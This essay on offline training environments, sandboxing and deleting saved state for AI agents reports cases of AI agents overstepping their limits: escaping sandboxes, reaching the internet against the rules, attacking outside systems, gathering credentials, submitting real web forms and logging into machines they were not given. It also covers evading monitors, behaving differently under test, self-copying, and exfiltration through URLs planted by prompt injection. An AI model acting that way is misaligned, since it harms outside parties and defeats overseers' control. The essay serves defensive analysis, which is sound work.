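A stored page can supply facts that the model's weights lack, but nothing from after the day OpenAI saved it. Links to pages outside the collection don't work. The model can't use a saved copy of a museum's website to email the museum or buy a ticket. Developers can partly solve this by building working imitations of websites. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a shop, a forum, a content management system and a site for software projects that researchers can run on their own machines. If the task is to create a new software project, a program checks whether that project exists on the imitation site.

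Unlike the live web, a fixed copy returns the same pages every time for the same search, so a developer can compare two attempts at a task fairly. One common form of cheating is also easier to prevent. OpenAI lists finding answers on public websites among the simple shortcuts that models take, and a developer who controls the collection can leave out the pages that contain the answers.

"Offline" describes what the model is allowed to reach. The computers it runs on still have some outside connections, which OpenAI needs to collect performance data, record logs and check the identity of people and programs. This is why the company doesn't simply unplug the network cable. To protect these connections, OpenAI puts each container inside a small virtual machine and uses firewalls and access rules around the physical servers to limit where any connection can go.

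OpenAI had its strongest models attack these barriers. In some tests, it assumed that the sandbox and monitoring had already failed, and gave the attacking agents full control of a server in a purpose-built replica, along with source code and documentation. OpenAI says the agents found ways to escape virtual machines, reach the internet and cross between isolated tasks. It says it has fixed the problems it found and added monitoring.

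One Hacker News user mocked OpenAI for giving a model all the tools and then acting surprised. Another replied that a test of a defence should favour the attacker. The second user seems right, since a barrier that stops only uninformed attackers is a poor one. But the results don't show how often a model would escape during ordinary training, when it has far less help.

### Goals, persistence or test conditions

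The companies and AISI agree that models acted against real systems and people, and that nobody had instructed them to do so. They are less sure why. The conditions varied between incidents:

| Incident | Assigned task | Live internet access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Cybersecurity | Forbidden |
| Anthropic, reported in July | Cybersecurity | Open by mistake |
| AISI, July | Cybersecurity | Allowed |
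| OpenAI, September | Identifying a person | Forbidden |

On July 30, Axios interpreted the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as a sign that the models were concentrating on their assigned tests and had no independent goals. Most later evidence supports this, including the days that agents spent on the scorer. The main exception is in OpenAI's August account, which describes how some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from the original task. The published excerpts don't show whether these agents had adopted a new goal or were still pursuing the old one very indirectly.

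OpenAI puts more weight on persistence. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. A newer model built for long tasks often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox. The September incident fits this description well, but persistence describes the behavior more than it explains it. A model could be just as persistent while using only permitted methods, so it remains unclear why these models treated a restriction as one more obstacle.

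Test conditions affected the results. The testers had asked the models to attack something, with safeguards off, and Anthropic had told its models that the setting was simulated. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* argues that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own, but that people can easily set them up to run an attack. The hundredfold drop under ChatGPT's normal conditions supports this view.

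When AISI replayed its scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When researchers asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that everything was fictional therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much their behaviour outside a test has improved.

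Researchers also disagree about how far isolation can solve the problem. Security experts told Alspach that tests of the most capable models may need environments with no outside connection. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. AISI works on both isolation and alignment, and says a test environment should prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

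Better evidence about the causes would require more access than outsiders have had. The transcripts are not fully reliable, since noze reports that 7% of those METR examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

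A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong criticized OpenAI for giving the investigators access only on very restrictive terms. Anthropic has agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's three incidents. METR can read transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it.

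## The argument for these limits and what they cost

The case for keeping models offline and deleting their saved files depends on four premises:

1. A model trained to complete tasks may use routes that nobody authorized.
2. Developers cannot yet rely on alignment and monitoring to prevent this.
3. Removing network access and saved state reduces what a mistake can reach.
4. The loss of usefulness is acceptable.

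The argument depends on all four claims. Someone who thinks monitoring already works well enough, for instance, can accept the other three and still consider offline training a waste of effort. The trade-off also differs between systems, since a product, unlike a training run, has customers who need current information.

### Routes that nobody authorized

The incidents of July and September 2026 are the best-known evidence that models overstep. One objection is that most of them happened in cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured under ChatGPT's normal conditions supports this objection.

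Models have also overstepped in more ordinary work. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude submitted real forms on websites and worked around sites' restrictions during tests and internal use. OpenAI describes similar behaviour in a model that its staff used for long tasks. The model once needed a command-line tool for a project tracker and started a second coding session with the usual restrictions off, although it could have done the job with them on. Another time, it found that a computing resource had disappeared and logged into other machines belonging to its user without a good reason. It also tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

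OpenAI judged these actions low in severity, and the web form harmed no one. But they show that a model can exceed its permissions even when its task isn't an attack. The objection is also weaker for training than for products, because unreleased models normally run with unfinished or reduced safeguards.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, argues that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic partly agree. Virtualization Review (2026) notes that OpenAI described its models as pursuing the benchmark's goal, and that Anthropic found no evidence of Claude pursuing goals of its own. This is a good reply to anyone who sees the incidents as a machine rebellion, but it does little to weaken the case for isolation, since better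 sandboxes are the natural remedy for an engineering failure.

### How far developers can rely on monitoring

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI bases its offline rule on the present state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and plans to keep the rule until better safeguards exist.

Monitoring has improved. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which its long-task model had misbehaved, using a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the unauthorized actions but missed some, including those described above. This is encouraging, but because OpenAI chose situations it already knew were troublesome, the replay doesn't show how well the system would detect new kinds of misconduct.

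Even a good monitor misses some unauthorized actions when there are enough runs. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tasks a week, one in 1,000 includes a serious unauthorized action, and the monitor catches 95% of those. It misses one every two weeks. If a sandbox contains 99% of the missed actions, one gets out about every four years. The four-year figure assumes that the monitor and the sandbox fail independently, which is optimistic, because a model that can deceive a monitor is probably also good at finding flaws in a sandbox.

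OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models into three tiers by the risk that people will lose control of them. A model in the middle tier can reliably escape detection by many kinds of evaluation, including monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, so they are better evidence of what it worries about than of what its current models can do.

Anthropic was more confident in August, saying that its safety guardrails prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two months later, it disclosed the episodes with web forms and cut live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic may still be right that its models behave better than OpenAI's, but it evidently decided not to rely on that.

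### What isolation can contain

Internet access was already forbidden in both of OpenAI's incidents, and the models got out anyway. This is a serious objection to the idea that an offline rule solves the problem. Anthropic's July cases came from a configuration error in another company's test environment. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model that Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a configuration error by an independent testing company left a route to the internet open. Only in the AISI tests had the people in charge deliberately allowed internet access, so that is the one case that a ban alone would clearly have prevented.

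The October changes were mostly to the engineering behind the ban. OpenAI used hundreds of billions of tokens on test attacks by its strongest models, including a forthcoming cybersecurity version of GPT-6 Astra. The models escaped virtual machines and passed hidden signals between machines that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including gVisor and the Linux kernel, which also helps other users of that software. Constantin reports that the models found no easy way out that OpenAI's monitors would miss, but that the company expects future models to discover flaws it doesn't know about.

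Imperfect isolation can still be worth having. An agent with an open connection can reach the internet through a single bad decision. If agents must first find and combine several flaws, fewer will succeed, and their attempts will give monitors more chances to detect them.

Some researchers want stricter isolation. About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed an open letter on October 13 calling for "strong sandboxing mechanisms including airgapping" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*). An air gap cuts off all outside networks, while OpenAI's offline environment keeps some outside connections. The signatories presented air gaps as a short-term measure for models capable of cyberattacks, and they also wanted independent oversight.

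### Practising on an imitation

A model trained only on stored pages may be badly prepared for the live web. Live websites change between visits, require logins, go down halfway through a purchase and sometimes contain text written to mislead an AI system. There seems to be no published live-web test comparing a model trained on stored pages with the same model trained on live ones, so the size of this problem is unknown.

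Developers can put many of these difficulties into the imitation and make some of them more common than on the real web. If one page in 100,000 on the real web contains hidden instructions, a model could practise there for a long time without meeting any. In the imitation, a developer can plant them in one page in twenty.

Consequences are harder to imitate. Ordering the wrong chair in a practice shop does no harm, and a model that has placed a million practice orders might treat a real one just as casually. Anthropic's July incidents give some reason to worry, because its models tended to dismiss evidence that they had reached real systems. Offline training could strengthen that tendency if the model learns to assume that every website is fake. A developer could counteract this by scoring careless actions in the imitation as if they had done real harm, though it isn't known how well the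 resulting caution would carry over to real systems.

Tests have the same weakness. A test without the internet access that real attackers have could underestimate what a model can do. A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is probably easier on an imitation web of a few hundred sites than on the real one. Offline testing is safer, but its results are less certain. Developers can make testing more realistic by letting staff use a model under close monitoring before customers get it, but by then training has finished and mistakes can affect real systems.

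### The cost to a laboratory

Until recently, people at AI laboratories described disconnecting development from the internet as almost unworkable, according to TechCrunch reporting cited by Kurfürst (2026) in *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu*. OpenAI has now done it. In August, the company wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its frontier research, but it gave no total. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold at that point, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

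Monitoring requires 20% more computing, the only cost with a published figure. If a laboratory's supply of computers is fixed, it can run about 17% less of the monitored activity, since 1 ÷ 1.2 is 0.83. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicts lower profit margins, longer waits for new agents and a higher barrier for companies that want to build leading models. OpenAI told The Register that it would not pass the monitoring costs directly to customers.

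A laboratory that adopts such limits alone may fall behind, a problem that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, raised in Fortune in October 2026. If offline training delays every laboratory's next model by a month, their order stays the same, but if it delays only one, the others gain a month on it. Much of the benefit, meanwhile, goes to outsiders like Hugging Face, which avoid having their systems broken into. The careful laboratory also has a fairly strong selfish reason to prevent another incident like July's, which led to weeks of paused research at OpenAI.

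There is some doubt about how far companies will limit their models unless they are forced to. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic softened an earlier commitment to pause development, and raises the question of whether financial ambitions will override safety concerns. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety measures, but it is voluntary and has no formal means of enforcement. The 400 scientists consider such commitments insufficient and want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's existing AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

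A shared standard would answer Adler's objection better than appeals to each company's conscience, if it covered all the main competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already ties the obligation to how dangerous a model is. A model that reaches the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A shared standard could use a similar threshold, so that developers of weaker models would not have to build defences they don't need.

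### Scores with and without search

The ideal way to measure what a model loses offline is to give it the same test with no tools, with code only, and with code and search. Developers rarely publish all three results, so the table combines pairs of results that OpenAI and Google published in 2025. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, AIME 2025 is the mathematics competition described earlier, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions from many subjects.

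| Model | Test | Tools added | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | SimpleQA | Search | 38% | 90% |
| o3 | AIME 2025 | Python | 88.9% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | Python | 95.0% | 100% |
| o3 | Humanity's Last Exam | Python and search | 20.3% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | Python and search | 37.5% | 45.8% |

Search made by far the largest difference on SimpleQA, where the model has to know an obscure fact or find it. The size of that gain is somewhat misleading, because SimpleQA consists of questions that GPT-4 had got wrong at least once, and the higher score comes from a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had adapted for search. Still, better reasoning is unlikely to close most of the gap, since Li found that recall of obscure facts has hardly improved at a given model size.

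The mathematics problems contain everything needed to solve them, so a model working in an offline sandbox is at no disadvantage. Humanity's Last Exam is an intermediate case because its questions often need both specialist facts and reasoning. Its published scores don't separate the search engine's contribution from Python's.

Web access is only useful to a model that knows how to search. BrowseComp, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark, tests whether models can find facts that are easy to confirm but hard to find. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of the questions without browsing and 1.9% with it, while OpenAI's Deep Research, a system trained for long searches, answered 51.5%. A developer who removed web tasks from training might therefore make the model much less capable while reducing risk very little. This is the best argument for training on an offline copy of the web.

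BrowseComp-Plus suggests that a fixed collection can support this kind of work. It pairs a selection of the BrowseComp questions with about 100,000 documents. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a simple keyword search over the collection and 70.1% with a better search method. The test favored the offline copy, however, because the collection was built to include the documents needed for the answers.

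### Libraries that have moved on

Programmers notice outdated knowledge quickly because software libraries change often. Version 2.0 of pandas, a popular Python library for tables, removed the `append` method that people used to add rows. A model that learned only the older version may still call it, and the program stops with an error. This kind of mistake is easy to fix offline because the error names the missing method and the model can search the installed library for a replacement.

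A change that produces no error is more dangerous. In NumPy, a library for numerical work, adding an ordinary Python decimal to a single number stored at 32-bit precision used to give a 64-bit result. Since version 2.0 it gives a 32-bit one, which keeps about 7 significant digits instead of about 16. The program runs either way, so a model writing code for the old behaviour may not detect that the result's later digits are wrong.

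GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark, contains 328 problems that require Python code for a particular version of a library. The leading commercial models solved about half of them. Many of the versions predate the models' training cutoffs, so part of the difficulty is recalling how each version works, which keeping a model up to date would not solve.

Supplying documentation doesn't always solve the problem. CodeUpdateArena (2024) tested open models on invented changes to existing Python functions, which no model could have learned. The models could not reliably use the changes even when a description of them came before the question. Newer models can probably do much better, judging by GPT-5's success at working out undocumented functions through trial and error. A strong model that has the current library and its documentation in the sandbox should therefore seldom need the internet.

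### What a stored copy can restore

A stored copy of the web can supply most of the obscure facts that a model's weights hold badly. How well it handles other facts depends on how often they change. If a developer replaces the copy every 30 days, a fact that changes once a year on average will be out of date in about 4% of lookups. For a fact that changes once a month the figure is 37%, and for one that changes daily it is 97%. (This assumes that changes come at random times and lookups are spread evenly over the 30 days.)

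However often the developer updates the copy, the model can't use it to act on live sites, read a page behind somebody's login or find out whether a website is working right now. The copy also leaves out whatever the developer didn't think to save. A model may then conclude that something doesn't exist because the search found nothing, which is worse than reporting that the information is missing.

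Stored pages are useful outside training too. Search Engine Roundtable describes an offline search setting for eligible ChatGPT workspaces, similar to the stored index that Codex searches. A company with sensitive documents might well accept slightly old search results to protect them, though a newsroom probably wouldn't.

### Systems that keep running or copy themselves

Limits on persistence address a different fear, that people might be unable to stop a system. If a session ends and leaves nothing behind, no one has to shut it down. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In its highest tier, a model can work on its own for long periods and acquire resources while people are actively trying to prevent it from doing so. Switching off such a model would not be enough if a copy were running elsewhere.

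"Copying itself" can mean two different things. One is a model copying its weights, which would be hard to do from a code sandbox. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2 terabytes in the common 16-bit format, about 370 times the disk space in Anthropic's code execution tool. The weights are also stored on other computers, which the sandbox has no permission to read. Deleting the sandbox's files every month does very little to reduce this risk. Encryption and strict rules on access to the weights are much more relevant, and OpenAI lists both among its protections.

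An agent could copy the program around the model, along with its notes and a key for the service that runs the model, much more easily than it could copy the model's weights. These might fit in a few hundred kilobytes. The copy would still depend on the original weights, so the developer could stop it by cancelling the key, if anyone noticed. Blocking network access and deleting saved files make this copying harder.

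Public evaluations test the parts of self-copying separately. AISI's RepliBench (2025) tests whether models can obtain money, computers and model weights, set up a copy and keep it running. When allowed ten attempts per task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of the 20 types of task, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest form. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. By the end of 2025, AISI was reporting success rates of over 60% for two leading models.

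Those numbers are less alarming than they sound, because doing one part is much easier than doing them all in sequence. A model with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps, and only one try, would complete the whole chain about 13% of the time, even without having to avoid detection. But these results are a year old, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The tests measure whether a model can copy itself when asked, not whether it would try.

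Ordinary work suffers when nothing persists. Voyager, for example, made slower progress in a new world without its saved programs. A model that analyses the same company's sales every week would have to work out what each column means again, and would repeat mistakes it had already corrected. Losing the setup matters less, since a developer can store a standard set of packages without keeping anything the model wrote.

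A reasonable compromise is for the model to propose notes and functions, and for later sessions to receive only those that a person has read and approved. This works well for a few notes a week and for code that a team would review anyway, but badly for an agent that produces hundreds of small tools, because the reviewer slows the work down or stops reading carefully.

Deletion has fewer drawbacks in training, where separate attempts at a problem are supposed to be independent. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July effectively gave them a shared memory. If an exercise is meant to teach a model to keep notes, the developer can provide a folder for that one task and delete it afterwards.

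### Four ways to allow less

A model can be given partial internet access instead of full access or none. For example, if a user wants last month's sales converted into euros at today's exchange rate, the model may only need access to a site that lists exchange rates.

An allowlist could let the sandbox contact only a central bank's website. That is enough for this task and leaves few places where the sales figures could be sent. A longer list is riskier because it might include a site, such as a code-hosting service, that accepts uploads from almost anyone.

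Read-only access, a natural response to Claude's behaviour with web forms, would let the model open any page but not submit forms, post messages or buy things. Reading can still send data out, though, because a request for a page includes its address, and an address can contain data. Hidden instructions could tell a model to open a page whose address ends with the company's sales total. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Deploys Web Index Defense Against AI Agent Data Theft* describes a partial defence. OpenAI's software checks whether an address is already publicly known, in which case it is unlikely to contain anything private from the current conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that this check doesn't make the page itself trustworthy and can't prevent every prompt injection.

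Human approval is the most flexible option. For example, a user can see a request to fetch an exchange rate and accept it. But approval takes attention, and people who have already accepted dozens of requests are likely to accept the next one without checking it carefully. Approval is also impractical for large training runs. If 1,000 agents make 20 requests each and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one, the reviews take about 167 hours.

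An offline copy could supply only the rate from the day somebody saved the page.

| Measure | What the model can still do | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Use approved sites | Contact with other sites | An approved site may accept uploads |
| Read-only access | Read current pages | Forms, posts and purchases | Addresses can carry data out |
| Human approval | Whatever a person accepts | Whatever a person refuses | Slow, and people stop paying attention |
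| Offline copy | Search saved pages | Contact with live sites | Old or missing information |

For training unreleased models, the offline copy seems the best of these. A practice task can use last month's exchange rate as easily as today's, and no team could review the requests by hand. For a finished product, a short allowlist with approval for anything unusual is often better, because the customer needs the current rate and is there to approve requests. If the data is very sensitive, it may be simplest to keep the sandbox offline and have the user type in the rate.
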